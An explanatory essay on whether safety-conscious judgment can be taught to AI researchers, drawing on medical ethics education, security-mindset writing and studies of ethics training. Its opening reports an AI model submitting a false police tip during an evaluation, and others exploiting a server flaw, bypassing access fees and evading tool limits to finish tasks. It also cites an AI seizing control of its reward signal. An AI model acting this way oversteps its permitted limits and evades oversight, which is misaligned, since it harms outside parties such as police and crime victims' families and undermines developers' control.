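# Can safety-conscious judgment be cultivated in AI researchers, and what evidence would show it?

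## What safety-conscious judgment means and why medicine is the comparison

Safety-conscious judgment is the settled tendency to notice possible harm in one's own work, to be truthful about it, and to act on it even when that requires personal sacrifice. People who design, train and test AI systems regularly need it to make decisions, such as whether to run an experiment, what to put in the write-up, and whom to tell when something has gone wrong. Outsiders see few of these decisions. The AI field has produced little direct evidence on whether such judgment can be cultivated in researchers, or how an observer could tell that it had been. Medicine has produced much more evidence about its own trainees, because it has spent decades studying how training affects their ideals and conduct.

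### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 entered a false tip in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The message began, "I may have information regarding this case," and described a made-up recollection of someone near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

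The tip landed in spam, for reasons the police did not explain, and never reached a homicide detective. Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the submission on September 28, which was 72 days after the event. It notified the department on October 7, nine days after that. The police had known nothing until then, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) confirms, and they called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable." (The full interval was 81 days, so two months is generous.)

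Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups sensitive form submissions with three other kinds of unintended action: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. It attributed most of them to "persistence," meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. That explanation seems to fit the Philadelphia tip rather badly, because the model's instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. Some person or group had written or approved the instructions with that omission.

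### Caution, candor and escalation

Caution means checking for harm, and slowing or stopping work when the risk is unclear. In this case, whoever set up the exercise would have needed to consider, before the run, where a form on a random webpage might lead. Most web forms are harmless, but a few go to a police department or a hospital. Someone who had thought about this could have banned submissions outright, run the exercise on offline copies of webpages, or arranged for a person to read the logs the next morning. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations in the autumn. This shows an organization being cautious after the fact, but not whether anyone had argued for the same step in July.

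Caution is also easy to confuse with reluctance. A researcher who halts every run tells colleagues no more about which runs are dangerous than one who halts none. This makes caution hard to measure, because counting objections doesn't show whether the researcher objected to the more dangerous runs.

Candor means reporting results, errors and doubts truthfully, including unwelcome ones. For the staff involved, it would have meant writing up the incident and including the embarrassing fact that the instructions never ruled out form submissions. Anthropic's published account includes that fact and the wording of the tip, which counts in the company's favor. But many people normally work on a corporate statement, so it is weak evidence of any one employee's candor.

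Speaking up is voicing a concern to a colleague or superior while the work is going on. Escalation is taking the concern to someone with more authority, inside or outside the organization, when speaking up has not resolved it. Suppose an engineer had spotted the tip in a log in late July, mentioned it to a team lead, and heard that it could wait. Telling the team lead would have been speaking up. Going over the team lead's head to a safety officer or a company lawyer would have been escalation, and so, as a last resort, would calling the Philadelphia police. Escalation is the more drastic step, since it uses up goodwill and may well harm the engineer's standing on the team.

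The engineer in that example is invented, because the published accounts do not show who wrote the instructions, whether a colleague questioned them, whether anyone read the log before September 28, or what happened inside the company during the next nine days. Several explanations fit the dates. Perhaps nobody looked for 72 days, in which case the monitoring was at fault and nobody's candor was tested. Perhaps somebody looked and dismissed what they saw. The nine days might reflect slow escalation, or an immediate alarm followed by legal review, since Anthropic had to notify several government agencies and brief the White House. An incident's outcome is therefore a poor guide to the judgment of the people involved. Assessing their judgment would require knowing what each person noticed and what they did about it.

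### From knowing a rule to acting on it

A rule against submitting forms would probably have prevented the tip, but better rules are not enough, because somebody has to notice when one is missing. The many broad principles in AI ethics are not enough by themselves either. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) observe in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, a training framework for engineers and reviewers, that an engineer can know fairness matters without knowing how to design a fair system.

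The psychologist James Rest developed the standard account of what lies between knowing and doing. Narvaez and Rest (1995), in *Four Components of Acting Morally*, present it as a model with four parts. A paper on nursing ethics, *The Nexus of Emotional Intelligence, Empathy, and Moral Sensitivity*, defines each part in a line, and the imaginary engineer with the log can illustrate them:

1. *Moral sensitivity* is recognizing that a situation raises an ethical issue. The engineer sees that one form among hundreds belongs to a police tip line, and that a detective or a bereaved family may be at the other end.
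2. *Moral judgment* is determining the right course of action. The engineer concludes that the run should stop and that the police should hear about it this week.
3. *Moral motivation* is putting ethical values ahead of personal interests. The engineer wants to report the tip more than to meet Friday's deadline or to stay on easy terms with the team.
4. *Moral character* is the perseverance to follow through. The team lead says to leave it, and the engineer raises it again with someone more senior.

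Rest's list doesn't include knowledge of rules. An engineer can recite the company's incident policy and still fail at the first step by not recognizing the log entry as a sign of an incident. *Judgment* is only one of the four parts of Rest's model, while "safety-conscious judgment" covers all four. Even in the narrower sense, judgment is more than rule-following. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience*, a study of professional moral learning, treats it as an evaluation that depends on who bears the consequences, what the professional's duties are and how the organization works. The third part of Rest's model corresponds to what that study calls ethical intent. A person may reach the right conclusion but not intend to act on it, or may intend to act and then give up when a superior disapproves.

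Writers often call the four parts stages, though *The emerging trends of healthcare professions' ethics education in recent 10 years*, a systematic review, adds that all of them must work together for a person to act well. A course that greatly improves one part can therefore improve conduct only modestly. Suppose an engineer succeeds at each part four times in five, and the parts are independent. The chance of succeeding at all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. A course that made moral judgment perfect and changed nothing else would raise that to about 51 percent. These figures are only an illustration, since the parts are surely not independent in practice (a person who cares more probably looks harder).

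Researchers most often measure the second component, moral judgment. Bebeau's *The defining issues test and the four component model* reviewed studies of how professional education affects ethical development and found that most of them assess only that component. Scores on such measures are related to observed behavior, but reviews find that they explain only roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variation in it, equivalent to a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4.

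Clinical writing is similarly lopsided. *Ethical Challenges and Considerations in Dysphagia Management*, a scoping review about the care of people with swallowing disorders, found plenty on sensitivity and judgment but little on motivation or action. It concludes that speech and language therapists are well equipped to recognize and reason through dilemmas, and suggests that time pressure, hierarchy and fear of litigation make it harder to act. That explanation is plausible, but a scoping review maps what a literature discusses, and action may be missing from the papers because researchers seldom looked for it. On the AI side, Prégent and Grinbaum's framework has the same gap. Its four competencies are identifying ethical issues, matching them to standard requirements, choosing measures to address them and reasoning through trade-offs. An engineer could master all four without practicing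 how to give a superior unwelcome news.

### Three statistical terms

Studies of training and character report their findings in a few standard quantities, and three of them matter most here.

An *effect size* (written *d*) is the difference between two group averages, expressed in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If scores on an ethics test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a trained group averages 75 and an untrained group averages 70, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

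An *odds ratio* is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. If 50 of 100 trained engineers report a planted fault (odds of 50 to 50, or 1) and 25 of 100 untrained engineers do (odds of 25 to 75, or one third), the odds ratio is 3, even though the share who report it is only twice as high in the trained group.

*Predictive validity* is how well a measure taken now predicts later conduct. Suppose a company rates new hires for candor and finds five years later that the high scorers have concealed as many failed experiments as the low scorers. The rating has no predictive validity, even if its questions looked sensible.

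### What medicine shares with AI research, and what it lacks

Medicine resembles AI research in several ways that bear on judgment. Doctors train through a long apprenticeship, which in America means four years of medical school and then usually three to seven as a resident under senior physicians. That leaves ample time for habits to form or decay. AI researchers also learn much of their trade on the job, from supervisors and senior colleagues. Trainees in both fields absorb a hidden curriculum, meaning what they learn from how an institution behaves rather than from what it formally teaches. Both fields are also hierarchical, so the person who notices a problem is often junior to the person who can stop the work. And much of the harm in both falls on outsiders. A patient bears the consequences of a surgeon's silence. In Philadelphia, a false lead would have wasted detectives' time and might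 have given a family false hope if it had got through.

The practical reason for the comparison is that researchers have studied ethics education in medicine and measured ethical capacities in its professionals. The systematic review of health-professions ethics education covers 145 publications from about a decade, and 81 of them discuss teaching ethics as a set of competencies that students can acquire. The number of publications doesn't establish their quality, but no comparable literature exists for the staff of AI companies. Bebeau, in *Evidence-based Character Development*, reports that people entering the medical professions lack full capacity in the processes Rest described, and that considerable variation persists after their professional education. The usual training therefore does not bring everyone to the same level, and these findings do not show whether better training could.

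The comparison with medicine breaks down in at least four places. A doctor needs a license to practice and can lose it, whereas anyone a company hires can train an AI model. Medicine also has disciplinary boards, and researchers can check earlier ratings of doctors' character against the boards' records. An AI company can dismiss a researcher for concealing a result, but the record stays inside the company. AI research therefore lacks both a sanction that may keep doctors careful and a record that would let anyone study who was careful.

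AI research also has no agreed code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computer scientists, has one, but people can work on AI without joining the society. Hundreds of other AI ethics guidelines are in circulation, by Prégent and Grinbaum's count of the literature. For measuring judgment, this is not much better than having none, because two assessors who start from different guidelines can grade the same decision differently. A low score may then reflect the choice of guideline more than the researcher's judgment. Doctors have fierce ethical disputes too, but they agree a good deal more on what counts as injuring a patient.

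The last difference is that the harms in AI research are often distant from the people who cause them, or caused by several people together. A surgeon sees the patient the next morning. The people who ran the Philadelphia exercise had no dealings with the family whose case was on the police website, and they hadn't chosen the site, since the pages came up at random. No one person was clearly responsible for the act either, because some employees had trained the model and others had presumably written the instructions, launched the run or been responsible for the logs. Rest's first step is harder when researchers can't see a victim, and his third is harder when each of them can assume the problem is someone else's.

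These differences affect how well medical findings apply to AI companies. A program that depends on visible patients or fear of losing a license should work more easily in medicine, so its failure there suggests it would fail in AI companies too, while its success is only weak evidence that it would work in them. Hierarchy may have the opposite effect. A junior engineer may find it easier to contradict a research lead than a resident does to contradict a surgeon during an operation, in which case medical results on speaking up would be too pessimistic for AI companies. That is a guess about how AI companies work, however, and a team two weeks from a product launch may be no easier to interrupt than a surgical team.

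## Four views: teach it, change the workplace, select for it, or rely on rules

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked how the field might prevent an AI disaster, the experts focused mostly on four things, including spreading a safety mindset through AI research. A company that wanted to spread this mindset could train its staff, change their working conditions, or hire different people. It could instead stop relying on mindset and build systems that stay safe whoever runs them. Each option has serious defenders, who disagree more about what produces good conduct than about what good conduct is.

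### Teaching: forming a professional identity

Richard and Sylvia Cruess, physicians at McGill University, make an ambitious case for teaching. They hold that medical training should give students a professional identity, so that they come to "think, act, and feel like a physician." (*Definitions of professional identity formation*, a review of 25 studies, traces the phrase to the sociologist Robert Merton and credits the Cruesses with popularizing it.) A course in professionalism is only a means to that end. A student who has merely learned the rules of honest practice may follow them while a supervisor is watching and drop them afterwards.

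In 1990 the medical educator George Miller set out what became a standard scheme for testing doctors. It has four levels of competence, each needing its own kind of test: *Knows*, *Knows How*, *Shows How* and *Does*. For an engineer who finds a false police tip in a log, these would mean reciting the incident policy, explaining how it applies to the log entry, handling a mock incident well, and handling a real one well. In *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), the Cruesses and their colleague Yvonne Steinert proposed adding a fifth level, *Is*, at the top. An engineer at that level reports the tip because reporting such things is part of being an engineer. The Cruesses think this is a more reliable sign of future conduct than good behavior alone, which a trainee can fake for an examiner.

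Such an identity forms slowly, through taking part. A student begins with small but real tasks, works beside senior doctors, imitates some of them, discusses what happened with a mentor, and gradually takes on more. The Cruesses want medical schools to guide this process deliberately by telling students that it is happening, training the doctors who serve as role models, setting aside time for reflection, and giving each student feedback on their progress. Students can negotiate some of the profession's norms, but not honesty and integrity, and the profession may exclude a trainee who rejects those.

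Trainees' own accounts partly support this picture. In *Professional Identity Formation in Clinical Medical Education*, a study across several institutions, participants described becoming a doctor as reconciling duties to patients, the health system and their own conscience, as well as acquiring skills. But *'Role Model Moments' and 'Troll Model Moments' in Surgical Residency* notes that it is unclear whether learners adopt the traits they say they admire in role models, and that they may pick up bad conduct unintentionally.

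The process works just as well in a bad community. A trainee who joins a team that hides its failures can become a full member by learning to hide failures. The Cruesses accept that professions reproduce their faults, and see this as a reason to manage the process deliberately. That may be harder in AI than in medicine, because AI researchers do not agree on what their professional identity includes. Many take their norms from universities, which value openness, or from startups, which value speed. Neither has much of a tradition of worrying about harm from one's own work.

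Ethics teaching in computing has mostly aimed lower on Miller's pyramid. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, founded by the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons, sends philosophers into computing courses to teach a session on an ethical problem raised by the course material. A machine learning class might discuss discrimination, for example. The hope is that students will treat ethical questions as part of technical work, whereas a separate ethics course can leave them thinking that such questions are somebody else's job.

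The framework that Prégent and Grinbaum published in autumn 2026 also relies on practice. A three-hour session consists of a half-hour introduction, 90 minutes of work in groups of up to seven, and a closing discussion. In one exercise, participants join a taskforce at RoboCab, an imaginary self-driving taxi service. One of its cars has stopped at a hospital entrance and is blocking an ambulance. Another has driven away from an airport with a passenger's medication in the trunk, and the company's software has recorded the stuck trunk as a hardware fault. The group lists the ethical issues, matches them to seven standard requirements from a European Union checklist, and picks at most eight remedies from a long menu. Because of the limit, participants have to set priorities and defend them, and the facilitator asks what would change their minds.

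The trainers noticed that computer scientists sometimes fixed on one technical problem and overlooked the rest of the scenario, and that beginners tended to adopt the opinion of the most experienced person in the group. Both habits matter for safety. An engineer has to resist the second, for example, when a team lead says a log entry can wait. A facilitator who keeps asking for reasons could plausibly weaken both habits, at least in the short term.

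No one knows whether the sessions have any lasting effect. Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilots with 432 participants. Only 15 were working AI researchers, engineers or developers, all in a single session in Serbia. They collected only informal feedback and did not measure learning outcomes. The pilots show that people can do the exercises and where they get stuck, but not whether anyone acted differently at work afterwards.

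### The workplace: what the surroundings teach and permit

In 1994, when doctors and the public were calling for more ethics teaching in medical schools, the sociologist Frederic Hafferty and the physician Ronald Franks questioned that remedy in *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education*. They argued that all of medical education is a form of moral training, that formal ethics instruction is only a small part of it, and that the hidden curriculum does more to shape a physician's identity. A lecture on candor, for example, may have less influence on students than years of seeing what happens to candid people.

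Hafferty and Franks challenged the common belief that a curriculum can convey information and reasoning skills but can never decisively influence a student's character or conduct. They wanted schools to integrate ethics seamlessly into all of training, and they warned that any curriculum has to work within a broader culture. Their view is fairly close to that of the Cruesses, who also treat ethics as a matter of identity. They differ mainly in emphasis, since Hafferty and Franks write about how the culture of medicine affects teaching, while the Cruesses write about how teachers can work with that culture.

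The sociologist Erin Cech found something similar among engineering students. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she repeatedly surveyed students at four American colleges about how important they considered their professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness. Their concern for public welfare fell significantly over the course of their education, and it was related to how much their programs emphasized these matters.

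Cech attributes the decline to three beliefs in engineering culture: that engineering is, or should be, free of politics; that "technical" work is separate from "social" matters and more valuable; and that existing inequalities are mostly fair because talent and effort are rewarded. A student who absorbs these beliefs can come to see a question about who might get hurt as a distraction from real engineering. This can happen without any teacher saying so, if problem sets never mention the people affected and the best grades go to students who don't ask. Cech's surveys recorded what students said was important, but not what they later did. She also thought that programs could produce more engaged engineers by dismantling these beliefs, so she wasn't arguing against education itself.

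Many software engineers recognize ethical problems in their work but struggle to get them resolved. For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and three colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, letting them name their own ethical concerns instead of asking about a fixed principle such as fairness. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to military uses, and some people doubted that their industry should exist. Employers' incentives and the engineers' own insecurity limited what they could do about these concerns, since a person who cannot afford to lose a job is less free to object. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not get a concern resolved. Widder and his colleagues conclude that programs that only help people identify issues are inadequate, and that engineers need more power, particularly collective power, to resolve them.

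People who answer a survey about ethical concerns probably have more of them than their colleagues do, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are. It is better evidence of what stops people from acting on them. In terms of Rest's four components, many of these engineers showed sensitivity and judgment without any special training, but stalled when acting would have meant giving something up. An ethics course that made them better at spotting problems might only leave them more frustrated.

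The two studies suggest different remedies. Cech found that concern itself declined, and giving staff more power to object will not help much if few of them want to. Widder and his colleagues found people who were still concerned but could do little about it. Appealing to their conscience will not help much if a manager can overrule them without consequence. A company that took both findings seriously would look at who can stop a launch, how managers respond to bad news, and what earns promotion. It would also protect objectors from retaliation, as whistleblower laws try to do from outside.

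### Selection: hiring people who see how things fail

Some people seem to notice hazards unprompted, and a company might do better to find such people than to try to train them. The best-known description of this talent comes from computer security, in the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008). Schneier describes SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. His idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. He writes that good engineering involves thinking about how things can be made to work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how they can be made to fail.

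Schneier has often speculated about how much of the security mindset is innate and how much is teachable, and he thinks domain expertise, such as cryptography, is far easier to teach. But he also praises an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach the mindset. Kohno's students wrote security reviews of everyday things such as traffic lights and dorm rooms. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and she worked out how a thief could do the same. Schneier adds that anyone can exercise the mindset by trying to see the world as an attacker would. A magazine column titled *Bruce Schneier: The Security Mindset* makes the stronger claim that nobody can teach the mindset directly. However, the IEEE Computer Society lists the column under Charles Severance's name, so the claim may not be Schneier's.

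Colin Percival, a programmer who specializes in security, disputes even the milder claim. In *Security is Mathematics*, he argues that universities have been training people to question hidden assumptions for centuries, and that the habit is not peculiar to security professionals. A single false assumption ruins a proof, so mathematics students get years of practice at looking for one. This is a good reply but not a decisive one, because mathematics departments also lose many students who never acquire the habit, and some of their graduates' skill may come from selection rather than training.

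Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the idea to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional who mostly speaks for him. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the dialogue and works on the risks of advanced AI.

Coral divides the mindset into two skills. *Ordinary paranoia* means imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer who worries that an intruder will read the password file, for example, encrypts the file and hides the key. The deeper skill is removing the assumptions that one's confidence rests on. A programmer with that skill is uneasy about assuming that nobody will ever read the file, and so has the computer store only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that it can check against what a user types but cannot turn back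 into the password.

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Coral says that talent "vastly benefits from training and practice." Thinking like an adversary is hard to teach but easier than the deeper skill, and some good methods exist. For example, one professor set a test that asked for the first hundred digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat. Coral suspects that many people will prove unable to think in the deeper way. For those with the talent, Coral suggests one exercise but warns that it probably won't work. They write down why they think a system is safe, look for the factual assumptions in that explanation, and ask whether they really believe each one.

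The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about organizations. Coral treats the mindset as separate from general intelligence and programming ability, so hiring brilliant people does not guarantee it. A company building something new and dangerous needs people with the mindset in real authority, because an adviser who has to win every argument will run out of goodwill. But people who lack the mindset have trouble recognizing it in others, so a founder without it may hire someone who merely talks well about risk.

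Coral also doubts that a little added caution can save a badly led project. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves them fivefold leaves them at 200,000 to 1, which is still practically hopeless. The same fivefold improvement would raise a project's chance of success from 15 percent to about 47 percent. On this argument, training is most worthwhile in companies that are already fairly careful. But the numbers are invented, and the argument depends on how bad the starting point is.

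A related article, *AI safety mindset*, comes from Arbital, a wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily. It suggests hiring people who can pinpoint flaws in safety proposals, preferably flaws they can demonstrate. Its example is Nick Hay, a student who examined AIXI, a mathematical design for an AI that maximizes a reward signal. AIXI's inventor had imagined that people would control the signal, but Hay pointed out that the AI could get more reward by seizing control of it. But the article also describes a training exercise for new researchers at MIRI. They write a simple program that would do something useful, or destroy the world, on an imaginary computer of unlimited power, and senior colleagues then argue about what the program would really do. So Schneier and Yudkowsky both think the mindset is hard to teach but not simply inborn, and Yudkowsky adds that some people may never learn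 the harder part.

These views are mainly the impressions of experienced professionals, and there is little research on them. For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 security professionals who strongly identified with the term. The paper divides the mindset into three parts: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them, and evaluating how much they matter. These parts develop in different ways, so a company might be able to teach one and have to hire for another. Some of the professionals said the mindset strained their mental health, work and personal relationships. Everyone in the sample claimed to have the mindset, so the interviews cannot show how they differ from colleagues who had the same training and never acquired it.

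*Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?* (Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee, 2025) studies a more useful group, students who have not yet taken a security course. If Yudkowsky is right that the gap is qualitative, scores on a good test of the deeper skill should form two clusters instead of spreading around one average, and training should move few people from the lower cluster to the upper.

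Even a perfect test of the security mindset would cover only part of safety-conscious judgment. It would identify people who notice how things fail, but it wouldn't show whether they tell anyone. Schneier himself describes the mindset as thinking like an attacker or a criminal. A company that wanted to hire for candor or willingness to escalate concerns would need other evidence, perhaps like the student records that Maxine Papadakis and her colleagues compared with later disciplinary action against doctors.

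### Rules: not depending on good people

Hiring for good judgment and teaching it both assume that people can have a stable tendency to act well. The philosopher Gilbert Harman attacked that assumption in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and John Doris developed the attack in *Lack of Character* (2002). Their position, called situationism, is that circumstances explain conduct better than character does. They draw on experiments in which small changes in circumstances had large effects on how people behaved.

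John Darley and Daniel Batson ran one of these experiments with students at Princeton Theological Seminary in 1973. Each student passed a man slumped in a doorway while walking to another building to give a talk. The experimenters had told some students that they were late and others that they had time to spare. Sixty-three percent of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10 percent of those in the greatest hurry. The odds ratio is about 15, but only 40 students took part.

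In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, an experimenter told each volunteer to give another person what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks. In an early version, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the maximum. In a later version, two other participants, who were secretly working for Milgram, refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 volunteers then went to the maximum. The drop presumably came from seeing others refuse rather than from a difference in the volunteers' characters.

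Harman concludes that ordinary talk about character may be deeply mistaken, because people credit or blame a person's character for an act and overlook the pressures behind it. Doris, who is more moderate, accepts that people differ in lasting ways but thinks most of these differences are local, meaning they hold only in a narrow range of circumstances. For example, an engineer might report every software bug but still present benchmark results too favorably. Doris draws support from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who in the 1920s gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Honesty in one kind of situation correlated only weakly (roughly 0.2) with honesty in another. Doris advises people to trust their character less and put more effort into choosing and arranging their circumstances.

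Virtue ethicists, who follow Aristotle in putting character at the center of ethics, have several replies. Rachana Kamtekar argued in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that the experiments test for a crude kind of trait, a tendency to behave the same way whatever the situation. Virtue in Aristotle's sense includes reasoning well about what a situation calls for. A seminarian who hurries past someone in need may be misjudging how much his promise to the people waiting for him matters, rather than simply lacking helpfulness.

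Others reply that virtue is rare. Aristotle never supposed that most people had it, so an experiment in which most people fail does not refute him, and 14 of Milgram's 40 volunteers did stop. But this defense makes the theory less useful to an AI company with hundreds or thousands of employees. A trait that only a few people can acquire is a poor basis for a training program, though it might still be a good basis for hiring.

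For anyone who wants to measure character, the most useful reply is that many acts reveal a person's tendencies better than one does, just as many questions test mathematical ability better than one. If single acts correlate at *r*, a standard formula gives the correlation between the averages of two sets of *n* comparable acts as *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.2 and ten acts in each set, the result is about 0.71. A weak correlation between single acts is therefore compatible with strong and stable differences between people. But under the same assumptions, a ten-act average correlates at only about 0.38 with the next single act. A company could learn a good deal about an engineer's general honesty from a long record and still be unsure what the engineer would do in a single critical situation.

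Some of the experimental evidence is also weaker than usually reported. Doris used a study in which people who found a dime in a phone booth became far more likely to help a stranger, but later researchers failed to replicate the result. In the seminary study, half the students were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and 53 percent of them helped, compared with 29 percent of the others. Writers often report that the parable made no difference, but the sample was too small to show whether it did. Doris's moderate form of situationism still holds. Circumstances matter a great deal, and people who feel sure of their own character probably underestimate them.

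Engineers can argue for rules without settling any of this. Rules here include physical and technical barriers as well as written instructions. The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents, argued in *Human error* (2000) that organizations cannot change the human tendency to err but can change the conditions in which people work. For example, hospitals removed concentrated potassium chloride from their wards after staff mistook it for harmless solutions and killed patients. After that, even a tired or careless nurse could not make that mistake at the bedside.

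The computer scientist Ed Felten makes a similar point about software in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog. Companies used to send automated email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody else registered it and received the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. The senders could have avoided this by thinking hard about what might go to that address, or by following a simple policy of never using an address they did not control. Felten prefers the policy, because thinking hard protects only people who are clever enough to foresee the problem.

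Yudkowsky agrees, even though he puts great weight on rare talent. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, he argues that an AI system that discovers a new capability should wait for an operator to approve its use, so that safety doesn't depend on the operator watching the system and pressing a stop button in time. Offline webpages would have given the Philadelphia exercise the same kind of protection, because nobody would have needed to imagine a police tip line.

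Somebody still has to choose the safer design and accept the delay. Coral's optimistic estimate is that a robust version of a novel system takes at least two more years or 50 percent more development time, whichever is less. A team under pressure to launch will need someone willing to argue for the extra time. People who don't share a rule's purpose can also get around it. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during the test, so for years the company sold cars that broke strict emissions limits on the road. Rules probably work best against mistakes that people want to avoid, and less well against harms that are new or that somebody profits from.

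### The facts in dispute

Most companies combine these approaches. How much to spend on each depends on facts that researchers can check, and medical researchers have already made some progress in checking them.

The case for teaching needs evidence that teaching changes conduct. A better score on an ethics test is not enough, because the test may measure only the lower levels of Miller's pyramid. If trained people reason better but behave like everyone else, Widder and his colleagues could explain the result by staff's lack of power to act, and the money would be better spent on giving them that power. If conduct improves and the improvement lasts, Hafferty and Franks were right to reject the belief that no curriculum can shape conduct.

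Another dispute is whether ideals weaken at work. Cech's surveys suggest that they weaken among engineering students, but don't show what happens over a career. Steady decline would undermine the case for relying on a single course early in training. It would undermine the case for selection nearly as much, since a company could hire conscientious people and gradually make them less so. If ideals mostly last and people stay silent anyway, fear and a sense of futility are more likely explanations than lost conviction.

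Training people to speak up is most likely to fail when they have to challenge someone senior. Someone can practice the right words in a classroom and still not say them when a senior colleague is impatient. Milgram's volunteers found it much easier to refuse after others had refused, which suggests that training a whole team may be more effective than training only its most junior member. The best comparison would give the same training to teams whose leaders welcome objections and to teams whose leaders do not. If only the teams with welcoming leaders benefited, the training's effect would depend on the workplace.

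Of the four views, selection depends most on measurement. An employer cannot hire for a disposition that no interview, test or reference can detect, and Yudkowsky himself doubts that people without the security mindset can recognize it. Teachers also need a measure to find out whether a course has worked. Doris would expect a rating from one setting to be a poor predictor of conduct in a very different one, while his critics would expect predictions to improve as observations accumulate across many settings. Employers who rely on barriers, such as taking potassium chloride off the shelf, have the least need to know who is trustworthy, but they still need to know it when deciding who may put the bottles back.

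## Whether ethics teaching changes conduct or only test answers

Ethics courses for scientists and engineers usually raise scores on the tests that follow them. It is much less clear whether they change what people do at work, because few researchers have tracked students after they leave the classroom. The best evidence that teaching can change conduct comes from cafeteria receipts, and choosing what to eat is much easier than contradicting a manager.

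### What the test scores measure

In *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017), Logan Watts and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, averaging the effect sizes from 66 studies of ethics instruction in the sciences, with 10,069 participants. The average was *d* = 0.48, about a medium effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained participant would outscore about 68 percent of untrained ones, compared with 50 percent if the training did nothing. In an earlier meta-analysis, published in 2009, Alison Antes and colleagues called the benefit modest.

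The size of the effect depended heavily on how the researchers measured it, and on whether the study appeared in a journal:

| What differed | Larger average effect (*d*) | Smaller average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| What the test covered | Knowledge: 0.78 | Moral judgment: 0.25 |
| Where the test came from | Made in-house: 0.77 | Off the shelf: 0.32 |
| Quality of the measure | Weaker: 0.57 | Average: 0.28 |
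| Publication | Peer-reviewed: 0.59 | Unpublished: 0.25 |

Knowledge tests cover facts, such as what qualifies someone as an author of a paper. Tests of moral judgment, such as James Rest's Defining Issues Test, measure how people weigh the reasons for and against acting in a dilemma, with higher scores for those who put principles ahead of self-interest or convention. A course can teach facts in an afternoon, but habits of reasoning take longer to change, so the gap between knowledge and judgment results is not surprising. It doesn't prove that teaching barely affects judgment, because the two averages come from different studies of different courses (27 results for knowledge and only 13 for judgment), and a course that drills rules may do little for judgment where another kind would do more.

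Such comparisons can be misleading, as course length shows. In the same meta-analysis, courses of under eight hours had an average effect of 0.61, and courses of 16 hours or more had 0.39. The difference is more likely to arise because short courses more often teach facts and test for them, while long ones attempt something harder, than because extra hours undo what students learned.

Tests of ethical decision making fell in between, at 0.51. In these tests, participants read about a realistic problem and say what they would do, which is closer to what an AI company wants to know. But a participant who says they would report a problem doesn't have to face the team lead who caused it.

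The gap between in-house and off-the-shelf tests may arise because teachers who write their own test can make it cover what they taught, while a standard test may miss it. Their students may also have learned to recognize the answer the teachers wanted. The averages are consistent with both explanations. Either way, a high score on an in-house test is poor evidence that someone would recognize a problem at work, where nobody describes it in the language of the course.

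The gap for measurement quality is more surprising, because weaker measures gave larger effects. An imprecise test should make effects look smaller, since random error widens the spread of scores and *d* divides the difference between groups by that spread. If only 64 percent of the variation in a test's scores reflects real differences between people, a true effect of 0.5 will appear as about 0.4. The larger effects suggest that the weaker measures were biased as well as imprecise. Questions with an obvious right answer would inflate effects in this way. However, many of the weak tests were probably also home-made, so the second and third rows of the table may partly reflect the same thing.

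Published studies reported more than twice the effect of unpublished ones. Journal editors may prefer positive results, or researchers may not write up courses that failed. If either is true, the true average is probably below 0.48. But unpublished studies may also differ in their courses and tests. A later meta-analysis of 30 studies of research-integrity courses found almost no difference between peer-reviewed and unpublished work (0.55 against 0.50), so publication bias is a reasonable suspicion but unproven.

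None of these figures measures conduct. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) point out in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* that Watts and colleagues did not use behavior as a measure of success, because almost all the studies tested reasoning, attitudes or knowledge.

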